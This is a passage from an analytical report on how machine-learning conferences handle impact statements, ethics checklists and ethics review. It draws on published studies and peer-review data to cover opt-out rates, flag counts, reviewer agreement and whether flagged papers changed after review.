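ICML later began requiring the statement that NeurIPS had abandoned. Jessica described the requirement as recent in February 2024, and its wording is almost identical to the 2020 NeurIPS call. Authors place the statement before the references, where it doesn't count toward the page limit. For authors with nothing to report, ICML supplies two stock sentences saying that the work aims to advance machine learning and has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

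ICML's stock statement makes official the kind of boilerplate that Hecht and colleagues discouraged. It spares theorists from having to invent a remote danger, and using it is more honest than claiming that the work has no consequences. But an author who has ignored an obvious danger can paste it in just as easily. ICML encourages authors to check whether they have something more to report, and warns that the statement will be apparent if someone later flags the paper for ethics review. Since 2024 ICML has also told authors who use datasets containing copyrighted material to address this in the impact statement, so the stock text is not enough for them.

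ICML's *Research Ethics*, which adapts the NeurIPS code, limits what authors need to foresee. They must make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods, applications or data, but they need not deal comprehensively with risks that arise when people apply general-purpose methods in "unforeseeable or speculative ways". This is a fair response to the complaint about prediction, but it also affects AI safety in the narrow sense. Researchers concerned about catastrophe often focus on what general-purpose methods might lead to, and the rule lets the people developing those methods leave that question to others.

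The forms reviewers use to flag papers differ in a similar way. NeurIPS has a box for "Safety and security". ICML's nearest categories are "Privacy and Security" and inappropriate applications, with weapons as the example. ICML also has a category for legal compliance and makes authors responsible for obeying the European Union's AI Act where it applies.

According to *Who Should Stop Unethical A.I.?* (Hutson, 2021), ACL began in 2020 by asking reviewers to consider the ethical impact of papers. ICLR has required the least of authors, with a code of ethics and an optional ethics statement.

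| Rules in 2026 | NeurIPS | ICML | ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What every author must supply | A checklist that covers ethics and societal impact | An impact statement | No impact statement |
| Where authors discuss harm | Anywhere in the paper, within the page limit | In a separate section, outside the page limit | In an optional ethics statement |
| Authors with nothing to report | Must still complete the checklist | May use two stock sentences | May omit the statement |
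| What happens if a reviewer sees a problem | Ethics reviewers comment, and program chairs can reject in extreme cases | Ethics reviewers comment, and program chairs can reject in extreme cases | Reviewers may raise breaches of the code |

At NeurIPS, an ethics reviewer effectively joins the group already assessing a flagged paper. The authors can read and reply to the ethics reviewer's comments, and the ordinary reviewers and area chair consider them before deciding. These comments can be decisive, since NeurIPS tells reviewers to request an ethics review only for a concern that would justify rejection if it proved correct. It also tells them not to lower their score while they wait for the ethics review.

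### Safety on the official topic lists

These rules apply to everyone who submits a paper, including those with no interest in safety or ethics. A conference's list of subject areas has a different purpose. NeurIPS (2020) explained that authors pick one primary area and any number of secondary ones, and that the program chairs use these choices to find suitable reviewers. Listing safety as a subject area therefore improves a safety researcher's chance of getting a reviewer who knows the subject.

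In 2017, before anyone had to write an impact statement, NeurIPS listed "Fairness Accountability and Transparency" among the applications of machine learning, along with privacy and "Game Playing". By 2020 the conference had a heading called "Social Aspects of Machine Learning" that covered AI safety, fairness and privacy. The shorter list in that year's call for papers still included fairness among the applications, so the organizers may not have fully decided where it belonged.

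The heading suggested that AI safety was a social matter, whereas "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had presented it as a technical one. But authors could also submit technical safety work under other headings. A study of safe exploration fitted under "Exploration" in the reinforcement learning section, and one on how a model behaves in unfamiliar conditions might fit under "Uncertainty Estimation". The label "AI Safety" therefore covered only part of the safety research that authors could submit in 2020.

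That year's call listed AI safety as a topic and required impact statements. By 2026 NeurIPS no longer listed AI safety by name, but every author still had to answer questions about societal impact. Safety might have become an ordinary part of other subjects, or the organizers might have given it less prominence, and the list alone doesn't show which. A column in Communications of the ACM pointed out that NeurIPS authors had to follow a code of ethics while the risks of AI had "yet to become a major topic" there.

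ICML and ICLR, by contrast, include safety in their 2026 topic lists. "Alignment" is less common as an official category. AAAI has used it since 2025 and ACL had adopted it by 2026, but ICML's list does not include the word. A paper on controlling a language model could therefore count as trustworthy machine learning at ICML and as alignment at AAAI.

### What the position-paper tracks admit

Topic lists help researchers who have a technical result, but those with only an argument can now submit to a position-paper track. ICML's track takes papers on "what should be done", while its main track takes papers on advances already made. The position track invites controversial papers on subjects such as regulation, copyright, open models and research ethics. One of the organizers' joke example titles calls for an end to research on the psychic properties of machine learning, so a serious call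 to stop a line of research would also fit the format.

Reviewers judge whether a position is important, well supported and likely to start a constructive discussion, but they don't have to agree with it. Authors must answer at least one credible opposing view in the main text and propose steps that named people or groups could take. ICML discourages nontechnical papers that promote unsupported opinions, and it requires positions to be falsifiable. Evidence could refute a claim that licensing would reduce accidents, but it's harder to see what evidence could refute a claim that companies owe the public more caution.

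ICML publishes accepted position papers in its proceedings, and researchers present them as talks or posters. The papers do not need an impact statement because ICML expects the papers themselves to explain their impact. A researcher can publish one without running an experiment, but its title has to begin with "Position".

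## What authors wrote in their impact statements

For *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the impact statements from all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2020, the year it required them. The median statement was 138 words long. The shortest was "Not applicable". The longest, for OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on those questions.

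These predictions about society came from a narrow group of people. Two-thirds of the papers had an author at a North American institution, 13 percent had an author at Google, and only three papers had one at an African institution.

### Who opted out

Ashurst and colleagues estimated how many authors opted out of discussing their work's impact. They assumed that any statement of more than 60 words was a genuine attempt, and read the other 361. They classified 185 statements, or 10 percent, as opt-outs, including 45 of the 74 they found ambiguous. The share would have been 7 percent if they had counted none of the ambiguous statements, and 11 percent if they had counted all of them.

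Opting out depended mostly on the subject:

| Main subject of the paper | Average length | Opted out |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 117 words | 25% |
| Optimization | 118 words | 24% |
| Applications | 203 words | 2% |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 211 words | 1% |

Three-quarters of the theorists wrote something, although they didn't have to. Differences between institutions were much smaller. Authors opted out in 11 percent of purely academic papers and 7 percent of purely industrial ones, but the industrial figure rests on only eight statements. The opt-out rate also doesn't show whether companies discouraged candor, since an employee can write at length about minor risks. Statements were longer in papers with only American affiliations (182 words) than in those with only Chinese ones (135 words). Writing in a second language may explain some of that gap.

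The share of authors who named no harm is harder to establish. Ashurst and colleagues searched for synonyms of "positive" and "negative" and found at least one positive word in 90 percent of statements and at least one negative word in 80 percent. They called this a crude proxy. The search would miss a warning that a method could put illustrators out of work, and it would wrongly count a mention of "negative examples" in the training data.

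### Themes, uncertainty and responsibility

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) examines the content of the 2020 statements. The researchers put the papers in random order and developed categories as they read, stopping at 300 statements because new ones were adding little. All three met regularly to discuss the categories, but only one coded the statements, so the counts depend heavily on one reader's judgment.

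Efficiency was the most common theme, appearing in 30 percent of statements, followed by bias and fairness (24 percent), robustness and reliability (21 percent) and privacy (19 percent). The environment appeared in 10 percent, and effects on jobs and on misinformation in about 6 percent each. Authors often presented a technical gain as good without saying who would benefit. Many described an algorithm as faster, for example, without discussing whether the speed might save energy or make surveillance cheaper.

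None of the categories concerns people losing control of AI systems. Ashurst and colleagues counted the word "safety" 202 times in the whole collection, half as often as "privacy", and the word can refer to self-driving cars as well as to highly capable AI. So in 2020, authors met the requirement mainly by writing about the concerns of AI ethics, along with the technical virtues that machine learning researchers already valued.

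Authors were more comfortable with uncertainty about their methods than with uncertainty about society. They warned that a guarantee would fail if an assumption was wrong, or that an approximation might break down without warning. Only 10 percent said anything about when effects might appear, and they usually said only that the effects were immediate or long-term. Some described benefits and then added a short caveat. One group ended by noting that any reinforcement learning method might be put to military use, adding, "Our work is no exception."

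About a quarter of the statements indicated who should deal with a problem, such as practitioners, companies, researchers or policymakers. Another 7 percent recommended action without saying who should take it. The rest, roughly two-thirds, apparently recommended nothing.

### What changed when statements became optional

Liu and colleagues studied the 2021 statements, which were optional and were supposed to focus on harm. They searched the accepted papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768, or 33 percent. A year earlier, 90 percent of authors had written more than an opt-out. Liu and colleagues checked only a dozen of the remaining 1,566 papers for discussions the search had missed, and found none. Even if the search missed discussions in a tenth of the 1,566, the share would be only about 40 percent.

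They then coded a random sample of 231 statements. Despite the new instructions, 36 percent discussed benefits, usually alongside harms. Fourteen percent warned of malicious users, who might make fake videos or spy on people, and 18 percent warned against using the method in the wrong setting. Only 11 percent proposed a way to reduce a harm, and only five statements described one that the researchers had put into practice. In one of the five, the researchers had devised an approximation that reduced the energy needed to train a large model.

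It isn't clear whether this was better or worse than in 2020. Nanayakkara and colleagues found suggestions for safe or effective use in 21 percent of that year's statements, but they counted general advice, such as checking a model's assumptions. Authors who wrote statements in 2021 also did so by choice, so they may have had more to say.

A few authors wrote about dangers that AI safety researchers study. One group mentioned the development of biochemical weapons. Another discussed AI agents whose behavior departs from human values, and suggested using data on people's preferences to adjust and filter the agents before release.

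Liu and colleagues were most concerned about where authors placed responsibility. Some told practitioners to take "care" without saying what that involved. Others said their paper added no problems beyond those of its subfield, or left the matter to future research. Liu and colleagues warned that writing such statements may strengthen researchers' belief that the consequences are beyond their control. That is possible, but one statement per paper can't show it, because authors may already have held that belief before writing. Passing on responsibility can also be reasonable, since a hospital knows its patients better than the researchers who designed the algorithm do.

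Ethics reviewers sometimes excused authors on similar grounds. One argued that the question of using two established datasets "should not be assigned to a single set of authors". Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews from 2021, which covered 50 papers. Reviewers asked authors to add material in 67 percent of the reviews and to remove something in 6 percent. They asked authors to identify or discuss a problem about twice as often as they asked for steps to reduce it. NeurIPS did not publish the ethics reviews of another 215 papers, all rejected, and reviewers may have made harsher demands in those. When authors replied to the public reviews, they always agreed to at least some of the suggestions. Nishi and colleagues followed flagged papers through later submissions to see whether the research itself changed.

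### Classifying two statements

Nanayakkara and colleagues quote two 2020 statements that show how much depends on the coding scheme. The first, 23 words from a theoretical paper, describes "theoretical work without any foreseeable societal consequence" and concludes that the discussion doesn't apply. In the second, Mate and colleagues discuss an algorithm they designed to help plan the work of community health workers. They write that it could give a wrong recommendation if a worker entered data incorrectly, and that its ability to plan for thousands of cases at once might encourage health services to replace the workers with automated calls and texts.

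| Coding scheme | Theoretical paper | Health-worker paper |
|---|---|---|
| Ashurst and colleagues | Opt-out | Genuine attempt, since it exceeds 60 words |
| Nanayakkara and colleagues | No consequences because the work is theoretical | Effects on jobs, a named group of people, and uncertainty about errors in use |
| Liu and colleagues | Minimizes negative impact | Probably harm from improper input, which suggests a lack of control |

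Liu and colleagues' scheme classifies these theorists as denying responsibility, but they could equally be described as following instructions, because NeurIPS had offered authors almost exactly that wording in 2020. Other theorists mentioned possible indirect effects. One group, for example, wrote that its results might help people design security tools that leak less private information. Nanayakkara and colleagues put such statements in a separate category, which made up 10 percent of all statements. About as many (9 percent) said that theory had no foreseeable, negative or ethical effects.

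The sentence about data entry is even harder to classify. Liu and colleagues treat mentions of harm from bad input as a sign that authors feel they can't control that harm. But they also recommend that authors consider harm caused by well-meaning users, and a tired health worker who types the wrong number is a good example. A coder who recorded only the category would miss the authors' useful observation.

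### Recent statements and checklist answers

Nobody appears to have published a comparable analysis of recent NeurIPS checklist answers or of ICML's impact statements. *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (2024) introduced a collection of ethics statements from ACL's archive of papers, which researchers could use for similar work on language processing. The closest recent study, *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), examined two conferences with different rules, plus 25 prominent papers.

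ISMIR, a conference on music information retrieval, offers authors an optional extra page for ethics. In 2024 authors used it in 37 of 133 papers, or 28 percent. Eight of those 37 statements didn't discuss the work's ethical implications, including six that mentioned only that an ethics board had approved the research. NIME, a conference on new musical instruments, requires a statement. Of 50 papers there that mentioned AI or machine learning, 49 had one, but many authors wrote a single paragraph that closely followed the conference's instructions about funding and consent. Similarly, many NeurIPS authors wrote short statements when they were required, and most wrote none when they were optional.

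Counting the answers to the NeurIPS checklist's question about positive and negative effects on society would be misleading, as three examples illustrate. These three can't show how common each kind of answer is.

Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2026) answered "no" for the new statistical test in *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, explaining that they had mentioned one benefit, less p-hacking (repeating or adjusting an analysis until the result looks significant), but had not addressed any negative effects. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a paper on using AI in peer review, answers "yes" and warns that researchers might game the system by collecting citations and that conferences might rely too much on automated scores. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) also answers "yes", but explains that the work is mostly theoretical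 and raises no social or ethical concern.

A simple count would group the last two papers together, although only *ReviewGuard* names a harm. It would also make Xu and colleagues look the least conscientious of the three because they answered candidly.

### What a statement can reveal

Authors sign impact statements publicly, often with their employer's name beside theirs, so the statements show what they thought was acceptable to say. Barnett and colleagues suspected that companies were reluctant to mention copyright. Companies may well be cautious about it, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Barnett and colleagues pointed out that 45 percent of the ISMIR statements that discussed ethics raised copyright infringement, compared with only 2 of the 25 prominent papers, most of which came largely from industry. The first figure covers only papers with a statement, while the second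 covers all the prominent papers, including those without one. Among papers with a statement, the shares were 45 percent (13 of 29) and 15 percent (2 of 13). Among all papers, they were 10 and 8 percent.

An impact statement's text can't show how much thought went into it. Researchers may argue about a danger for weeks and then write one bland sentence, or one of them may write a fluent page on the night of the deadline. In a survey by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault, most authors had spent less than two hours on the statement.

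A statement also cannot show that the research changed. Nanayakkara and colleagues noticed that authors described the effects of finished work, probably because NeurIPS announced the rule after many projects were well advanced. They suggested interviewing researchers and comparing statements with the same community's later work to find out whether writing a statement influenced the next project.

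### Ritual and norm

Critics say impact statements have become a ritual that authors perform because a form requires it, and there is some evidence for this. In 2020, several authors repeated NeurIPS's ready-made sentence. *Tool-Genesis* (2026) has an "Impact Statement" section that contains ICML's instructions for writing one, including the stock sentences, and nothing about the paper. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) begins its checklist explanation of how the work meets the NeurIPS code of ethics with "Nothing was harmed in the process of writing this paper." The joke doesn't prove that its authors were careless, since they may have been right that they had little to report.

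The usual reply is that a ritual can establish a norm, because people who have to fill in a section every year may come to expect it in other people's papers and eventually plan for it. Computer security researchers have more experience with this than machine learning researchers. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) reports that reviewers in that field generally expect ethical reasoning, and that researchers consider writing about ethics a normal part of preparing a paper. But one participant thought requiring an ethics section from everyone would turn it into boilerplate and reduce its value.

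In 2025 USENIX Security became the first of the four leading security conferences to require an ethics section in every paper. The best argument for the requirement came from a researcher interviewed for *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), who said the papers with the most ethical problems "are the ones that don't realize that ethics is applicable". If that is right, an optional statement will miss many of the papers that most need one. Other interviewees had mixed feelings about the requirement, but some said that junior researchers learn from reading these sections and that a short explanation is enough when a study raises no ethical issues.

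The NeurIPS figures give the norm argument only limited support. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite an earlier study of influential machine learning papers, which found that explicit discussion of social benefits or harms was "extremely rare". A third of NeurIPS papers in 2021 included one, so the practice continued after the requirement ended. But NeurIPS was still prompting authors to discuss harm, so habit alone can't explain the figure. Writing about harm is also a weaker norm than avoiding it.

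Researchers who measure internet traffic raised a related problem in *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025), where one described ethics sections as potentially "performative". A one-line statement may come from a team with little to report or from one that has overlooked something serious, and a reviewer can't easily tell which. The NeurIPS checklist helps somewhat, because authors who answer "no" or "not applicable" are supposed to explain why. Barnett and colleagues object that these answers sit in a long, tedious list that doesn't reach the paper's readers, and that researchers learn from such lists to see ethics as bureaucracy.

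## What peer-review records show about ethics flags

NeurIPS first tried ethics review in 2020. Any reviewer could flag a paper, but the organizers passed a flagged paper to a pool of ethics advisers only if its technical reviews were strong. Prunkl and colleagues report that 13 papers got that far. NeurIPS rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact statement or remove a problematic dataset. Such conditions are harder to ignore than a checklist, which an author can fill in without much thought.

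NeurIPS promised not to reject any paper solely because of its impact statement. The four rejections were consistent with that promise, which didn't cover the research itself. All four papers had strong technical reviews, so they were probably rejected on ethical grounds. The distinction between the statement and the research was less clear for conditionally accepted papers, because authors who refused to rewrite a poor statement could presumably have lost their acceptance.

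In 2021 NeurIPS sent flagged papers to ethics reviewers even if they had little chance of acceptance, because the organizers wanted the process to educate authors. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. NeurIPS conditionally accepted eight papers and eventually accepted all eight. It rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds because its authors could not realistically make the necessary changes before the final version was due. It also rejected a paper from the separate datasets and benchmarks track, partly for ethical reasons.

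NeurIPS also accepted flagged papers less often, accepting 16 percent of them compared with 25.6 percent of all submissions. At the overall rate, about 25 more would have been accepted, and the one formal ethics rejection accounts for only one of these. Reviewers may have judged the others more harshly once they saw a flag. But Bengio and colleagues found that some reviewers flagged papers they simply didn't like, for instance because the results were poorly presented, and those papers were unlikely to be accepted anyway.

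### How often reviewers raise a flag

Flags have become more common since then, though the share of submissions flagged has risen less sharply than the number. Nishi and colleagues counted 107 flagged submissions at ICLR in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026, but the conference also became much larger in those years. ICLR (2026) reports 19,525 valid submissions that year, so reviewers flagged 5.6 percent of them.

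The rate for 2022 has to be estimated from submission totals for 2021 and 2023. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,978 ICLR submissions in 2021, and Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2024 Statistics* lists 4,955 in 2023. If the 2022 total was between the two, reviewers flagged between 2.2 and 3.6 percent of submissions. The number of flagged papers rose tenfold, but their share of submissions only about doubled.

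| Conference | Submissions | Flagged | Share | Decisions on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% | 8 conditional acceptances, 1 rejection |
| NAACL 2021, main track | 1,797 | 143 | 8.0% | 7 conditional acceptances, 1 of which became a rejection |
| ICLR 2022 | About 3,000 to 5,000 | 107 | 2.2–3.6% | No figure |
| NeurIPS 2022, all tracks | 10,858 | 474 | 4.4% | No total |
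| ICLR 2023 | 4,955 | 190 | 3.8% | 5 conditional acceptances |
| NeurIPS 2023, all tracks | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% | No figure |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 1,100 | 5.6% | No figure |

The NeurIPS totals for 2022 and 2023 come from NeurIPS (2023), which labeled them preliminary. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022), written by the people who ran that process, gives a slightly higher 2022 count of 500 flagged papers, with 419 in the main track and 81 in the datasets track. In 115 of the main-track cases, the reviewer had not said what kind of problem the paper raised. The ethics chairs checked all 115 by hand and found no apparent problem in 103.

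In 2023 NeurIPS required main-track reviewers to name at least one area of concern when they flagged a paper, and the overall rate of ethics flags fell. The ethics chairs saw the drop as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. The new form may also have discouraged reviewers from flagging papers without a specific concern.

The biggest change in what reviewers flagged was in concerns about discrimination, bias and fairness, which rose from 13 percent of flagged main-track papers in 2022 to 31 percent in 2023. (NeurIPS gave 34 percent for 2023, but it had divided that year's count by the previous year's total.) Some of the increase probably comes from better labeling on the form, since up to a third of flagged papers in 2022 had no named area or only "I don't know".

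In 2023, reviewers raised ethics flags on 11 percent of submissions to the NeurIPS datasets track, compared with 3.2 percent in the main track. In 2022, the ethics chairs confirmed problems in 31 of the 81 flagged dataset papers, mostly involving issues such as consent, privacy and copying material from websites. They considered 25 of the problems serious and another four severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. None of the NeurIPS ethics categories in those years mentioned people losing control of an AI system, so these figures are much more informative about AI ethics than about AI safety in the narrow sense.

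In 2023, an ICLR rule kept some questions about future harm away from ethics specialists. *Ethics Review Process for ICLR 2023* reports that the program chairs went through 190 flagged papers and decided which to send to an ethics committee. They did not send papers flagged because a language model might be biased, unless the model had been deployed or threatened immediate harm. The committee discussed at least 20 papers in detail. ICLR accepted five papers conditionally, and it either accepted the rest after their authors clarified matters or rejected them on technical merit.

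ICLR also counts cheating as an ethics issue. The *Code of Ethics Cases* it described in 2024 concerned plagiarism, submitting the same paper twice and collusion between reviewers and authors. In 2026 it treated undisclosed use of language models as a breach of its code. Part of the rise in flags may therefore come from reviewers who suspected that a chatbot had written a paper, rather than from new concern about harm to society.

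### Two committees, mostly different flags

Only eight NeurIPS papers in 2021 had ethics flags from more than one reviewer. In 97 percent of flagged papers, only one reviewer had raised a concern. An experiment that year showed how much depended on who the reviewers were. The program chairs duplicated a tenth of the submissions and gave the two copies to separate committees, without telling the reviewers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, analyzed the 882 duplicated papers that were still under review when authors received their first reviews.

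| | Second committee flagged it | Second committee did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee flagged it | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| First committee did not | 19 | 840 | 859 |
| Total | 22 | 860 | 882 |

If both sets of committees had flagged papers at random, the expected number of papers with two flags would be 23 × 22 / 882, or about 0.6. There would be three or more such papers only about 2 percent of the time, so the reviewers were probably responding to something in the papers. But when one committee flagged a paper, the other flagged it only about 13 percent of the time.

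Cohen's kappa is a standard measure of agreement, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It is useful here because two committees that rarely flag anything will agree about most papers simply by leaving them alone. The formula is

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of papers on which the committees agreed and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. Beygelzimer and colleagues published the counts without working out kappa for the flags, but the calculation is short. The committees agreed on 3 + 840 = 843 papers, so *p*<sub>o</sub> is 0.9558. By chance they would both flag a paper with probability (23/882) × (22/882) and both leave it alone with probability (859/882) × (860/882), which add up to 0.9503. Kappa is therefore 0.0055 / 0.0497, or about 0.11. One more shared flag would raise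 it to 0.16 and one fewer would lower it to 0.07.

Decisions about acceptance were also inconsistent, but less so. The committees made different decisions on 23.0 percent of the papers, whereas random decisions would have produced disagreement on 35.1 percent. That gives a kappa of about 0.34.

The ethics reviewers' record suggests that ethical judgments are no more subjective than technical ones. Two ethics reviewers read each of 202 flagged papers in 2021. From the percentages Bengio and colleagues published, both saw an ethical issue in about 39 percent, neither did in 35 percent, and they split on the remaining 26 percent. That gives a kappa of roughly 0.5, so they agreed at least as well as committees did about acceptance. The comparison favors the ethics reviewers somewhat, because kappa tends to be low for rare events and ethical issues were common among papers that already had a flag.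 They were less consistent about whether the authors had properly acknowledged an issue, splitting on about 35 percent.

The main weakness was in deciding which papers the specialists saw. Late in the process, the NeurIPS chairs searched the submissions for keywords and found papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices that nobody had flagged. They also found papers using datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. Bengio and colleagues recommended running such searches early in future, so that ethics review would depend less on reviewers' instincts.

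About 4 percent of ACL submissions get a full ethics review. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* require reviewers to justify each flag, but according to ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations*, reviewers who flag a paper still usually leave the justification box empty or write something like "None". ACL also says it is a common misconception that every paper about ethics needs an ethics review.

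A paper testing whether a chatbot will help plan a poisoning would be an obvious candidate for an ethics flag because it names a dangerous subject in its first paragraph, while a paper that makes the same chatbot more capable without mentioning poison might not be flagged. The published counts of flagged papers don't show how many were about safety or ethics.

### The disagreement at NAACL

NAACL, the North American conference of the ACL, had more flags per submission in 2021 than NeurIPS or ICLR. Its ethics chairs asked reviewers for a written reason and dropped the flags that turned out to be spurious, according to their *Ethics Review Process Report-Back*. That reduced the number of flagged papers across three tracks from 156 to 113. A committee of 38 people from 22 countries then reviewed the remaining papers, and nobody received a paper by researchers in their own country, to protect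 committee members from repercussions at home. Of the 30 papers not already heading for rejection, the chairs recommended accepting 11 as they were, accepting 15 on conditions and rejecting four on ethical grounds.

The program chairs had the final say and imposed conditions on seven papers. For most of them, the chairs required clarification of how research on human subjects had been handled, or whether data collection had followed the source websites' terms of service. NAACL accepted six of the papers and rejected the seventh.

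NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* calls ethics review highly valuable but argues that a conference committee is the wrong body to do it. By the time a paper arrives, the study is over. A university's institutional review board can discuss a project with its researchers for months while they are still designing it, and a legal department knows more than a conference committee about terms of service. The program chairs wanted conferences to accept approval from these bodies as sufficient. They admitted that researchers without access to such bodies would need an alternative, perhaps a standing board at the ACL.

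The ethics chairs hoped that ordinary reviewers would eventually consider a paper's effects on society as routinely as they consider whether its experiments test its hypotheses. Ethics would then be part of how reviewers judge a paper's quality, whereas the program chairs would treat it as a condition that authors meet elsewhere before peer review begins.

The program chairs were right about the timing, but their solution has a gap. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues point out in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) that under American federal rules, institutional review boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained from research. Many boards also decline to review AI research that involves no human subjects. A conference that relied on these boards would check how researchers treated their annotators, but not what other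 people might do with the finished system.

### What authors changed after a flag

Late criticism could still be useful if authors acted on it before submitting the paper elsewhere. Nishi and colleagues looked for this in 47,893 ICLR submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026. They found 2,498 submissions with an ethics flag, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. Authors often change a paper's title, abstract or coauthors before resubmitting it, so the researchers searched a public index of publications for combinations of the three. They read the 601 most promising matches and confirmed 446 resubmissions.

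For each one, they located the reviewer's concern and compared the relevant parts of the old and new versions.

| What changed | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as a longer discussion of harm | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as data or experiments | 5 | 1% |

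In 370 cases, or 83 percent, the authors did not change the methods and procedures in question. In the other 76, they made changes such as removing people's identities from the data, obtaining an ethics board's review or adding a safety evaluation.

The 83 percent figure may make ethics review look weaker than it was. Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS often asked only for a fuller discussion, and if ICLR reviewers did the same, some of the 153 authors who changed their wording had done everything the reviewers asked. Other flags were mistaken. At NeurIPS in 2021, both ethics reviewers saw no issue in 35 percent of flagged papers. If the same share of ICLR flags were baseless, about 156 of the 446 papers needed no change, and the 76 papers with real changes would be 26 percent of the rest, which is better but still low.

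Authors may have changed a method for reasons unrelated to the flag, so 17 percent is closer to an upper limit on how often review redirected these projects. Nishi and colleagues also point out that they could not count authors who abandoned a project because of a flag, which would be the strongest effect. They found no resubmission for three-quarters of the rejected and withdrawn papers, and many of those from 2026 had hardly had time to reappear. They did not compare ethical criticism with technical criticism, and authors may ignore most of what reviewers tell them after a rejection, whatever the subject.

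To learn about motives, Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers. In most, only one of three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, while the others discussed technical matters. Authors often replied at length and conceded part of the point, but left the concession out of the next version. The researchers suggest that this happens because reviewers lose their leverage. A reviewer can raise a score during the discussion, but after rejection the authors will probably never meet that reviewer again.

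The researchers requested interviews about all 25 papers, and three authors agreed. One described the resubmission as mostly similar, with another table and more metrics. Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared peer review to a "coin flip". The third had made larger changes, cutting the part that reviewers focused on, rewriting the introduction for computer scientists and recruiting 5,000 people for another round of annotation. This author considered some of the criticism fair but thought computer science reviewers had great power over "what stories get seen". The third interview is a rare account of the field's boundary from someone who had rewritten a paper to cross it, but three interviews can't show how common any of these attitudes is.

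Nishi and colleagues want conferences to require authors who resubmit a paper to disclose any earlier ethics flags confidentially. A new ethics reviewer would then assess the concern without seeing the previous review. This second assessment is essential because two committees rarely flagged the same paper in 2021, and without it one reviewer's mistake could affect a paper at later conferences.

They also propose an ethics review before authors submit the full paper, while the data and experiments can still change. Stanford had already moved the review even earlier, to before the grant.

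### Reviewing a project before it has money

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review began in 2020 by reviewing proposals for grants from a large AI institute at the university. The institute chooses which proposals to fund, but releases no money until the researchers complete the review. Applicants write a page or more on the risks to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world. They must also explain what principles would reduce those risks and how their design applies them. The organizers added this requirement after early applicants named a danger and then argued that it was unlikely.

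At least two academics read each proposal, one from a related field and one from a different discipline. The panel reviewing a proposal for AI tutors in schools asked whether schools might use the tutors to replace teachers, and whose learning the data would represent. It also noticed an ethical problem in the technical design, since a system rewarded for keeping pupils engaged over the long term might concentrate on those who were easiest to keep and neglect poorer pupils, who drop out more often. The researchers agreed to design the system for use with a teacher in the room, test it with diverse groups and work with specialists in educational equity.

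In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for further work on all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41. Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the small grants. Of those who answered, 58 percent said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

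The gap between this figure and the 17 percent at ICLR is weaker evidence for early review than it looks, because the two figures measure different things. Nishi and colleagues compared texts, while the Stanford researchers reported on themselves to the university that had just paid them. Some had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review, and a third of the people surveyed didn't reply. The interviews allow a closer comparison. Of 16 researchers, four named a concrete change they had made, one of whom had reconsidered the whole research question and put privacy at the center. Six more expected the review to affect a project that had barely started. Five saw no effect, and the last said the advice might have helped if the data had not already been collected.

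By that measure, a quarter of the Stanford researchers had changed something specific, which is not far above the ICLR figure. Better evidence for early review is that the panel raised risks the researchers had not mentioned in 26 of the 35 small proposals, while most of the researchers could still do something about them. However, the arrangement depends on a funder willing to withhold money, and it does not cover companies that pay for their own research.

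### Acceptance rates by subject

Ethics flags show how reviewers treat research that might cause harm, but not whether they disfavor research about harm. The most direct evidence on that question would be a comparison of acceptance rates by subject. Xu, Dai and colleagues compared rates for 50,289 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026, which was possible because ICLR publishes its rejected papers. They used software to sort the papers into topics by title and abstract. The overall acceptance rate was 30.4 percent, and topic rates ranged from 18.3 percent for recognition to 46.0 percent for radiance fields, a way of representing three-dimensional scenes.

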